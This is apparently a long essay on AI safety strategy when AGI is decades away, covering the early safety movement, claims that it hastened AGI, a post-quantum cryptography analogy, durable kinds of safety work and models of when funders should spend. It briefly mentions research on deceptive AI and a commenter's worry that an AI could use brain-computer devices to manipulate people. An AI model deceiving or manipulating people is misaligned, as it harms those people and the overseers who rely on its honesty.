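Companies did adopt simpler versions of the idea that AI should help people judge AI. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. A company that sells coding software would want such a tool anyway. The theory of debate has less commercial value and might have arrived much later without people who worried about AGI. Irving has now worked on it at OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, so his experience wasn't lost when he changed employers.

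### The people who started early

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. He was dismayed that so many of them were discussing a technology that didn't exist, and wrote an article saying so. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

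He remembers meeting three people in particular. Chris Olah went on to found much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside an AI model do, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell was then studying for a doctorate in philosophy and now shapes Claude's character. Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal and later founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Askell and Shlegeris weren't yet working on AI safety full-time, so people who had started earlier may have helped to recruit them.

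Matthews also says that he doesn't remember everyone he met, and people are more likely to remember those who later became famous. He works for a foundation that has funded AI safety for years, though he criticises himself at some length. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, because companies have their own reasons to understand their models.

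The movement's effect is easier to see in AI governance, since few companies would have paid people to build that field. Research careers also outlasted research programmes. Evan Hubinger was writing about deceptive AI at MIRI in 2020, while MIRI's main research programme was failing, and later led work on the same problem at Anthropic.

### Did early concern bring AGI nearer?

But some of the people who pursued these careers helped build the technology they feared. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace wrote in 2023 that ideas about alignment, and the communities around those ideas, played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), they said they would feel better about a world in which none of the three existed, though they were quite uncertain.

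*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to* (Remmelt, 2023) lists early investments in DeepMind by Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. The charity Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, put $500 million into Anthropic. Tallinn also invested in Anthropic. Salon (2024) accused him of fuelling a race that he thinks could cause human extinction.

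OpenAI's founders also said they were acting out of fear. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for preferring people to digital life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, notes that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, so he had a reason to stress the company's charitable origins. But Altman wrote his message long before the dispute.

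In November 2015, according to emails OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring board approval before the release of any technology that could endanger humanity. The board turned out to have less power than this suggests. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Safety research may have sped up AI development as well. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), henryaj gives the example of scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more data and computing power. They made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. Several of the people who worked them out were worried about AGI. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to use 10,000 chips for one model when many of his colleagues doubted it would work. henryaj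 admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

The main reply is that other people would have built the same systems. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text had nothing to do with alignment. Computing power was also getting cheaper every year. If companies had started building large models later, they could have moved faster once they began, leaving less time to study each generation.

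Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Habryka thought ChatGPT alone had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of training on human feedback. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the extra $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano thought that increase would speed up AGI by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it closer by one to four weeks overall.

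Habryka replied that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most investment, perhaps by a factor of three to five. If the effect grew in proportion, one or two weeks would become three to ten. He also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, which might not be apparent from an average number of weeks.

Neither estimate includes the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, which probably matters far more. Few AI researchers took AGI seriously in the early 2010s, so people who worried about it were a large share of those who did. If they hadn't started these companies, it isn't clear who would have spent so much on AGI so soon. Google had the money and the researchers, but it was slow to release a chatbot until it had to compete with ChatGPT.

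Bringing AGI closer can cancel the benefit of starting safety work early. Suppose safety researchers start a years earlier than they otherwise would, but their concern brings AGI h years closer. If every year of research is worth the same, the early start helps only if h is less than a. If each year just before AGI is worth k early years, it helps only if h is less than a/k.

Eight years passed between MIRI's research plan in 2014 and ChatGPT in 2022. If later years are worth the same as early ones, the early start added useful research time overall unless it brought AGI more than eight years closer. If later years are worth ten times as much, as Christiano has suggested, bringing AGI just under ten months closer would cancel the gain. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is well below that. But anyone who believes that AGI would be two years further away without OpenAI should conclude,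 on these assumptions, that the early concern removed more useful research time than it added.

The rule leaves out any benefit from having worried people in charge. Defenders of the companies say it is better if the leaders who build AGI take extinction seriously. Critics answer that a company in a race has to behave much like its rivals, whatever its founders believe. Both may be right, since a founder who cares about safety can pay for a good safety team and still release models too quickly.

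The charge of speeding up AI applies much less to some early safety work than to the rest. MIRI's theorems did little to speed it up, and studying how to verify a treaty doesn't make computers more capable. Most of the suspected harm came from persuading rich and ambitious people that AGI was possible and enormously important, and then from funding the companies they started.

That risk was probably greatest when hardly anyone was trying to build AGI. Today one more convert makes little difference to companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars. But people who expect AGI in thirty years from a quite different design face something like the situation of 2010 again. If Byrnes is right that the important ideas are still unfashionable, a persuasive paper about their dangers could also help a company find them.

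### A thirty-year head start on quantum computers

Outside AI, cryptographers have a much longer record of preparing for a machine that doesn't exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to split a large number into its prime factors. RSA, a method that protected much of the world's private communication, is secure only because ordinary computers can't do this in a reasonable time. Nobody could build a large enough quantum computer then, and many physicists doubted that anyone ever would.

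Researchers looked for codes that a quantum computer couldn't break. Codes designed for this purpose are called post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 how to base cryptography on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and Oded Regev introduced a more practical lattice problem in 2005. NIST, the American standards institute, asked for proposals in 2016, and cryptographers sent in 82. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page its staff still update, records that NIST published three standards on 13 August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

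Some of this work would have happened without Shor's algorithm. Robert McEliece had designed a code in 1978 that is still thought to resist quantum computers, and one of the three standards is based on signature methods from the late 1970s. But NIST probably wouldn't have run an eight-year contest to replace codes that worked well.

Organisations now have to replace the old codes. In October 2026, Moody, Perlner and colleagues set out how NIST will make the change (*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). Ivezic follows official dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep bringing them forward (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, 2026). Two years after the standards came out, Poireault asked more than a dozen security companies how they were working the new codes into their product plans (*How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum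 Era*, 2026).

The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a rule for deciding when to make the change. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old codes, and z the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break them. People need to act now if

x + y > z

The years of secrecy count because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them when the machine arrives. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later". With invented numbers, the rule works like this:

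| Data | Secret for (x) | Replacement takes (y) | Machine arrives in (z) | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card numbers | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | In 15 years |
| Medical records | 25 years | 10 years | 30 years | 5 years ago |
| Medical records | 25 years | 10 years | 50 years | In 15 years |
| Names of spies | 60 years | 10 years | 50 years | 20 years ago |

If a hospital starts switching codes now and the machine is thirty years away, it will still be sending records in the old code up to year 10. The last of those records must stay secret until year 35, but the machine will be able to read them from year 30, so the hospital should have started five years ago.

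The last two rows are the most interesting for someone with long timelines. The machine is fifty years away in both, but a hospital can safely wait fifteen years, while a spy agency should have started twenty years ago.

The rule also helps explain why some replacements are further along than others. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a study in which MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, found that companies were already shipping new methods for agreeing on secret keys, while new digital signatures lagged behind. Keys protect secrets that a spy may be recording now. A forged signature usually matters only once the machine exists, so x is close to zero for signatures. That makes the delay easier to understand, but signatures may still take many years to replace, and some official deadlines fall in 2030 and 2031.

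Mosca's rule assumes that a replacement for the old encryption already exists. None did in 1994, so a cryptographer then had to add the years needed to find one. Suppose she expected a quantum computer that could break the old encryption in 2040, 46 years later, and wanted to protect medical records for 25 years. The research and standards took 30 years, and in 2022 the White House hoped to finish most of the American switch by 2035, 11 years after the standards. Together with the 25 years of protection, that makes 66 years, so she would already have been 20 years late when Shor published.

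Hanson could reply that the serious effort took only eight years, from 2016 to 2024. That would reduce the total to 44, and the cryptographer could have waited two years. But the contest entrants relied on two decades of lattice research, so eight years is a fair estimate only if somebody has already done that work.

Estimates of when the machine will arrive have also moved, as forecasts of AGI have. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million. Nobody has built a machine that large, but organisations that expected plenty of time now have less.

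With AGI there is no secret to protect, so x drops out and the rule becomes the one Russell applied to the asteroid. Cryptographers could estimate y, the years of preparation needed, from earlier changes of encryption method, but nobody has aligned an AGI, so any estimate of y for AGI is little more than a guess.

Cryptographers also knew exactly what the threat was from the start, because Shor's paper gives the steps by which a quantum computer would break RSA. They therefore knew which mathematical problems to avoid and could invite everyone to attack the alternatives. The defences could still fail. A scheme called SIKE, based on a 2011 idea, had reached the fourth round of NIST's contest when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. They did so before NIST had made SIKE a standard, so the contest served its purpose.

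Alignment researchers can't hold a contest like that for AGI, because they have no AGI to test their methods against and don't agree on what would count as breaking one. In 2014, MIRI's mathematicians sensibly tried to describe the problem as precisely as Shor had, but the machines that arrived didn't fit their description. Cryptographers also had the advantage that their new codes did nothing to speed up quantum computers, whereas human feedback made chatbots easier to sell.

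## If AGI is at least thirty years away, which work is worth doing now?

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord argues that governments should prepare for early and late AGI at the same time. He gives the example of a town below a volcano, which needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption this year but can also build earthworks to divert the lava if it has ten years. Someone who gives AGI no chance of arriving within thirty years doesn't need the equivalent of an evacuation plan, but still has to decide which long-term projects are worth starting this far ahead.

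Few people could defend being certain that AGI is at least thirty years away. Assuming it is still useful, because any remaining case for early work can't depend on the chance of AGI arriving soon.

### Building capacity first

When Ord wrote about the timing of safety work in 2014, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so his advice closely fits someone who expects AGI in thirty years or more. He began with nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that policy mattered more. She couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, but if she had waited, she would have depended less on luck.

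Other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes. But besides serial depth, Ord gave three reasons to do some work early: course setting, self-improvement and growth.

Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less work they waste. Ord's example was a movement that trained specialists in one danger when it should have trained people who could work on any danger. He counted his own essay as course setting.

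Self-improvement covers gains in a person's or organisation's abilities that last with little upkeep. Someone can use a degree for forty years if they take it at 20, but for perhaps fifteen if they take it at 50. For organisations, Ord thought it particularly important to lower the risk of collapse. A group with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 21% chance of lasting thirty years, while a group with a 2% chance has about 55%.

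Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because recruits recruit others. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later on. A movement has to grow by about 17% a year to multiply a hundredfold in thirty years, or by 8% to multiply tenfold. Ord expected fast growth to stop once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to persuade. He also warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

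He then roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If he meant to compare both with the same later research, an early recruiter would do a hundred times as much good as an early researcher. He didn't derive these figures from data and only called them "quite plausible". But the ranking would hold even if they were far off. If early research were worth half as much as later research, and growth twice as much, growth would still be four times as good.

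Hundredfold growth is harder to believe in now than in 2014 because AI safety is much better known. Recruiters meet fewer people who have never heard of it, and some of their recruits would have joined anyway. Recruiting can also backfire, as it may have when people who feared AGI helped found the companies now racing to build it.

Ord's advice also depends on the date because he wanted people to concentrate on building capacity for about a decade and then do more direct research. Over time, career advice might change from movement building to gathering flexible resources such as money, and then to specialist technical work. The first decade ended in 2024. People who still expect AGI around 2040 have therefore reached the direct research stage of his schedule, but someone who expects it no earlier than 2056 would have to restart the schedule.

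### How much direct research is left?

Ord allowed some exceptions. People may need early research to find out whether the danger is real, or which parts of it to focus on. Research can also make a subject respectable enough that mainstream academics will work on it. A movement that only talks in the abstract will struggle to raise money and keep its members. In all these cases, he said, the reason for doing the research is its effect on direction or growth.

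These exceptions justify more early research than one might expect. Suppose the findings from a year of research now are worth only 0.1 years of later research. If that work also attracts one extra year of other people's research within the next thirty years, the total is 1.1 years, slightly more than the one year gained by waiting. Attracting a single good doctoral student could add several years.

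Buck Shlegeris made a similar point in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), a talk he gave while working at MIRI. He thought many safety researchers would value a year of research just before AGI five or ten times as much as a year of research now. But people who want a large field by then have to start building it early, and its researchers need something to do in the meantime, so they may as well do the best safety research they can.

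Research that people do for these reasons should differ from research they do for its results. Someone who wants academics to join should pick a clear problem on which others can check and extend the work, even if a more obscure problem matters more. A field also needs only a limited amount of this research, since the fifth convincing demonstration of a danger will attract fewer people than the first. Ord's exceptions therefore justify a small, open research programme thirty years before AGI, but probably not a large one.

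In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord added that direct work is more neglected now because AI safety will probably attract many more people as AGI approaches. That could justify doing more direct work now. Suppose the value of one extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. Someone who joins a field of 1,000 then does ten times as much good as someone who joins a field of 10,000, which would cancel the tenfold loss from nearsightedness. But the argument holds only if people in 2026 can find problems that will still matter in 2056.

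### Which work survives a new kind of AI?

AI methods could change completely in thirty years. As Ord pointed out, large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. This table ranks five kinds of safety work from most to least likely to remain useful after such a change.

| Kind of work | What people could still use | What they would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Judgement, teaching posts, professional networks | Technical knowledge of current systems |
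| Policy and institutions | Legal powers, expert staff, contacts between governments | Rules and tests for today's models |
| Foundational theory | Descriptions of problems, proofs that something is impossible | Methods that assume the wrong design |
| Research on other designs | Most of it if the guess is right | Most of it if the guess is wrong |
| Fixes for present systems | Experience, some tools | Most of the fixes |

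People trained in AGI safety now can adapt to new technology, but few of today's students will still be working if AGI comes much later than 2056. The most useful of them may therefore be those who become teachers.

Policy lasts longer when it doesn't depend on the details of a technology. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every two years, developers in thirty years could match such a model with about a 33,000th as much. The current threshold wouldn't cover their system, but an agency with good engineers and the power to inspect companies could write a new rule.

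Ideas for checking a treaty can also take years to find. In the interview, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to show each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Rival countries could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips. But if AGI needed very few chips, counting them wouldn't help much.

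Ord also thinks people underrate moral norms. Around 1900 many intellectuals expected people to redesign future generations as soon as they knew how. Scientists can now edit human embryos, but hardly any want to make genetically altered children. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

A norm against one kind of AI research may stop being useful as the technology changes. Ord would like researchers to feel ashamed of building AI systems whose reasoning people can't read, but some future systems may not reason in words. A more general norm, such as refusing to build an AI that its makers can't switch off, would be useful for longer.

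Researchers can do theoretical work without knowing how AGI will be designed. Shlegeris suggests solving easier versions of the problem, such as how to do good safely with an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick. This computer could run any program that an ordinary computer can, so a safe way to use ordinary machine learning would also solve the easier problem. The harder problem therefore remains unsolved as long as nobody can solve the easier one.

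This is a sound way to discover difficulties, but it may be a poor way to find solutions. A theorist thinking about infinitely powerful computers in 2014 would have had little reason to study how machines could imitate human writing, which Byrnes credits for the common sense of today's chatbots. Shlegeris would answer that safety researchers shouldn't rely on facts about current methods, because those facts may stop being true as AI systems get smarter.

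He also compares AGI to the control software for a satellite that will carry nuclear weapons for forty years. Programmers who think about security at the start can choose a design they can prove safe, which may be impossible if they leave it to the end. Early choices in ordinary software can also last for decades. Dennis Ritchie created the programming language C in the early 1970s. It doesn't check whether a program writes past the end of the space set aside for a piece of data, so a mistake can overwrite neighboring data. In 2019 Microsoft said that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors.

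Research on designs other than language models is more of a gamble. Byrnes studies how small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem lead people to care about friendship or justice, because he wants to know what an AGI's programmers should write in its reward function. If AGI doesn't work like the brain, most of this research will be useful only as neuroscience.

Work that helps only if AGI takes one form can still have a higher expected value than work that helps whatever form it takes. Suppose a programme like his would be worth 100 units if AGI is brain-like and nothing otherwise, while a theory project would be worth 20 units either way. The programme has the higher expected value if the chance of brain-like AGI is above 20%. People who doubt that language models will lead to AGI should therefore give the alternatives more weight than most AI companies do.

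Technical fixes for present systems are the easiest work to leave to others. Shlegeris notes that nobody needs to campaign against cars with guns in their steering wheels, since drivers wouldn't buy them. Customers likewise complain when a chatbot invents facts or deletes their files, so companies have a strong reason to fix these problems. Such work may be worth doing for today's users, but someone certain that AGI is thirty years away should fund it as AGI safety only if it also trains people or answers a question that will still matter after the current models are replaced.

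### Plans for a long wait

Funders can neglect slow projects even when they correctly predict when AGI will arrive. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave a median of about 2075 for AGI. He observed that if every funder pays for the top few projects on the same list, the rest get nothing. If that list favors projects that help soonest, a project that would help in thirty years may never get started. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders see no good ones to support.

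Benson-Tilsen's list includes enhancing human intelligence. He thinks alignment may be too hard for people with today's abilities to solve in time. If enhanced people could solve it, having them a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

The timing of enhancement is tight even if AGI is thirty years away. If enhancement means choosing or altering embryos, a child born in 2031 would be 25 and just starting a research career in 2056. The plan therefore makes more sense for people who expect AGI in fifty years than in thirty, unless someone finds a method that works on adults. Enhancement would also be ethically controversial, and some of the enhanced people might decide to build AGI sooner.

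He would also like some people to develop what he calls "confrontation-worthy empathy", which means understanding AI developers well enough to be heard when telling them that their success would kill everyone. He admits this is an extremely high bar. If AGI is thirty years away, many of the people who will build it are still at school, so all anyone can do now is learn the skill and teach it.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post proposed a broader list, including better ways for groups to make decisions, social networks that polarise people less, and devices that connect brains to computers. The commenter conceded that an AI might use such devices to manipulate people. Better public decisions would help with almost any danger, so work on them would stay useful for a long time. But many people already want them for other reasons, and it is hard to estimate how much a better social network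 would reduce the risk from AGI.

Weaker AI could also change the world in which people eventually build AGI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list challenges that very rapid AI progress could bring, such as new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and governments that make their own values permanent. Most of these could appear in milder form if AGI took thirty years instead of three. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and a few companies control the leading models. If a dictatorship used AI to stay in power until 2056, it could be in charge when AGI arrived. Early work on current AI is most useful for AGI when it prevents damage that later generations would find hard to undo.

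Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to bring change slowly. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In their 2025 essay of the same name, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, which means acting before any harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

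They sort their proposals into four groups, and expect three of them to help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring AI developers to disclose more;
- defending against particular dangers, through early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, among other things;
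- spreading AI widely, by encouraging competition and the release of models that anyone can download.

They accept that the last group could make a superintelligence harder to control. Conversely, restricting AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same faults.

This conflict is less pressing for someone certain that AGI is thirty years away. Nobody could use a model released today to build an AGI before 2056, so governments could encourage open models now and restrict them later. They would have to keep the ability to change course, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Changing course may be difficult once thousands of companies depend on open models.

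In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying security experts to find flaws in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. They also want companies that make DNA to screen their orders better, and governments to keep track of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether the attacker was a person, a person using AI, or an AI acting alone.

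They think American governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict AI companies quickly by executive action. With thirty years to work, slow legislation is less of an obstacle, though politicians also have more time to put it off.

Resilience is a good choice for people who disagree with each other about AGI, but it can't replace alignment. Screening DNA orders blocks one way of causing a catastrophe, but a superintelligence might find several others. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who call resilience the most neglected defence, include alignment in a broad set of defences.

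### When something else comes first

Early work on AGI safety can be useless if some other change comes first. Shlegeris imagined a world where AI was 500 years away but whole-brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running it on a computer, was 20 years away. He said people in that world obviously shouldn't work on AI safety. He made up the dates, and actually expected AGI to come before brain emulation. His point was that a simple argument for AI safety, that AGI would be powerful and nobody knows how to align it, leaves out what else might happen first.

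He meant changes so large that making concrete plans for the years after them would be foolish. He considered biological threats the most likely to come before AGI. Nuclear or great-power war, lasting dictatorships and brain emulation came next, followed by climate change, and finally asteroids and supervolcanoes. Widespread genetic engineering of people would also count, so if Benson-Tilsen's plan to enhance human intelligence succeeded, people might have to rewrite their plans for AGI.

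The risk that some change will make today's work obsolete before AGI arrives is modest over thirty years but very high over several centuries. The table shows the chance that no such change happens before AGI, assuming the chance of one is the same every year.

| Years until AGI | 0.2% chance each year | 1% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | 74% |
| 100 | 82% | 37% |
| 500 | 37% | 0.7% |

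Some early work would still be useful after such a change. A nuclear war might destroy the institutes and scatter their staff but leave the theory in libraries. Emulated brains could read the old papers and continue the research. Although theory ranks below institutions if only AI changes, it may last longer if society changes too.

Shlegeris had another reason to doubt very distant work. Most of the ways he thought his research could matter seemed very unlikely to work if AGI was more than fifty years away, and he would "really rethink" his life plans if he learned that it was. The only technical problem he could think of that people had solved decades ahead was protection against quantum computers, and he suspected that cryptographers had worked on it mainly for fun. Their codes have since become official standards, so the example looks stronger now than it did in 2020.

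Shlegeris's own case for working on AI safety shows how far a thirty-year wait would weaken it. He multiplied his confidence in each of five steps and got about 14%: 95% that cheap AGI would change the world greatly, 60% that it would probably come within fifty years and before any rival, 70% that thinking ahead helps, 70% that developers would use a good solution, and 50% that his research was the right kind.

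Only the 60% depends directly on the date. The person in the earlier table who is certain that AGI is at least thirty years away gives a 40% chance that it comes between thirty and fifty years from now. Multiplying that by a 75% chance that nothing else comes first gives 30% in place of the 60%, and the product falls to about 7%. Ruling out AGI for the next thirty years therefore halves the figure his case rests on, and ruling it out for the next fifty reduces that figure to zero.

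That doesn't mean nobody should do the work. Shlegeris thought his 14% understated his enthusiasm for his job, and he was deciding only about his own career. The first few people to work on a distant problem may do much more good than the next hundred.

### Choosing between AGI and nearer dangers

A funder comparing AGI with a nearer danger has to consider how much delay would set back the work on each, as well as which danger is worse. Work to prevent a pandemic in 2035 can't wait until 2040, but much of the work on AGI can if AGI won't arrive before 2056.

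Suppose a funder can make one grant now and another of the same size in fifteen years, and wants to spend one on AGI safety and one on preventing pandemics. Here are some invented figures for the two:

- There is a 1% chance over the next thirty years of a pandemic that ends civilisation, with the danger spread evenly over that time. A grant removes a hundredth of whatever danger remains. It therefore prevents 100 catastrophes in a million if the funder makes it now, or 50 in fifteen years.
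- There is a 75% chance that people reach AGI without an earlier upheaval, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. A grant made now removes a thousandth of that danger, which prevents 75 catastrophes in a million.

The best order then depends on how the value of the AGI work would change over fifteen years. The last two columns show the total for both grants.

| Value of the AGI grant if it waits | Catastrophes prevented per million, AGI grant first | Catastrophes prevented per million, pandemic grant first |
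|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 125 | 850 |
| The same | 125 | 175 |
| One tenth as much | 125 | 108 |

Ord estimates that specific research may be worth ten times as much later, which is like the top row, and that growth could be worth ten times as much now, which is like the bottom row. With these figures, the funder should begin with AGI only if the AGI grant would lose more than two thirds of its value by waiting. Founding a research field might meet that test, but fixing a fault in a current chatbot would not.

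The answer depends heavily on how much good the AGI grant does. If it prevented ten times as many catastrophes, the funder should begin with AGI even if waiting would reduce the grant's value by only about 7%. Nobody can estimate the grant's benefit precisely for a danger thirty years away, so two careful funders could reasonably choose opposite orders. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and reject such calculations for policy, because there are no similar past events or reliable models from which to estimate the risks of AI.

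The table counts only catastrophes that end civilisation. Work on preventing pandemics also protects people from smaller outbreaks, while research on AGI may not help people much until AGI arrives. Anyone who gives little weight to future generations has another reason to start with pandemics. Some work, such as screening DNA orders, helps with both problems, and a funder who can't choose between them could begin there.

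A person choosing a career usually has less freedom than a funder. An experienced virologist would probably do more good by preventing pandemics, while a mathematician might contribute little to a hospital but a lot to a theory of alignment. Enjoyment can also change the answer. When Shlegeris compared possible projects, he counted the ones he really enjoyed as two or three times as valuable.

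## How much should be spent now if AGI is decades away?

A funder who accepts that some early work is worthwhile still has to decide how fast to spend. Spending now gets research done sooner, which matters if AGI arrives soon, but leaving the money in the stock market pays for more research later, which was one of Hanson's reasons for waiting.

Suppose a funder has $10 million, and investments return 5% a year after inflation. In ten years the money will grow to $16.3 million. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before then, waiting funds an average of $14.7 million of research before AGI arrives (0.9 × 16.3), compared with $10 million from spending today. If the chance is 50%, waiting funds an average of only $8.1 million. The two plans fund the same average amount when the chance is about 39%.

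This calculation overstates the case for waiting because it treats every dollar of research as equally valuable. If AGI were only five years away and nobody had done any safety research, the first few million dollars spent on it would probably matter much more than the same sum added to a large field in 2056.

### A fund that can buy research instantly

Michael Dickens built a fuller model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In this model, a single fund pays for all AI safety research. Once a decade, the fund chooses how much to spend, and the rest earns a return. If it has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, the AGI is friendly and the fund can spend its remaining capital on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies.

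Dickens treats both the arrival date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe as uncertain, and gives each a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, the true figure is as likely to be at least ten times the median as at most a tenth of it. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300 must therefore also give it a 5% chance within 3 years. This means a log-normal forecast can't represent certainty that AGI is at least 30 years away.

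The best rate of spending depends on the median date:

| Median date of AGI | Best spending, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for a decade, then 1–2% if AGI hasn't arrived |
| Around 2050, roughly thirty years away at the time | 3% a year at its peak |
| In 100 years | Nothing for fifty years, then about 1% a year |

A low spending rate can still mean a large budget if the fund has grown. At an annual return of 5%, $100 million left invested for fifty years becomes about $1.15 billion. Spending 1% of that would come to $11.5 million a year, nearly four times the $3 million from spending 3% of the original $100 million.

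The low rates partly come from how Dickens values leftover money. Its value is the logarithm of the amount, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so the fund never spends everything. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the fund spent far more each decade, sometimes all it had. Shorter timelines still meant faster spending in that version, which makes this conclusion more secure than the 3% figure.

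Dickens reused the model with labour in place of capital after a reader asked what would happen if people were scarcer than money. This version assumed that safety starts with 1% of the workforce it would probably require and that capacity building returns 20% a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do only capacity building until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Dickens also adjusted the model to reflect that someone who does research in one decade can usually do more in the next. This hardly changed the plan up to 2080, though Dickens wasn't sure the adjustment was right.

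This is a more extreme version of Ord's advice to build capacity first, and it needs very fast growth. A workforce that grows 20% a year becomes 237 times larger in thirty years, which would take it from 1% of the size needed to more than twice that size. At 8% a year it would reach only 10%. With a median of 2050, there is also an even chance that AGI arrives before the research begins. Following the plan means giving up on those cases to have a larger workforce in the rest. Real movements also can't separate building capacity from doing research this neatly, because students learn research by doing it.

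### A model in which haste is expensive

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, made it costly to buy research in a hurry. Their funder divides its spending between research and influence over the people who develop AGI. Both lose value with time. Influence halves in about 2.8 years as new companies overtake the ones that safety advocates know, while research loses about 3% a year. If x is a year's spending on research and R is the stock of research so far, then in their standard case:

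yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research that year, and a tenfold increase produces about twice as much.

Research and influence together determine how prepared people are, which Cook and Corlouer call S. The chance that AGI goes well is then an S-shaped function of preparedness:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

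Here S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance of AGI going well, and l sets how steeply that chance rises with preparedness. Extra work helps little when preparedness is very low, a lot in the middle of the curve, and little again near the top. In the "hard" case, AGI would have had a 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022, and the curve is shallow. The "medium" case starts at 10% and the "easy" case at 25%, both with steeper curves.

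A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible AGI dates, but doesn't always find it. The model also has about forty inputs, which Cook estimated after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

This table gives the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
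|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

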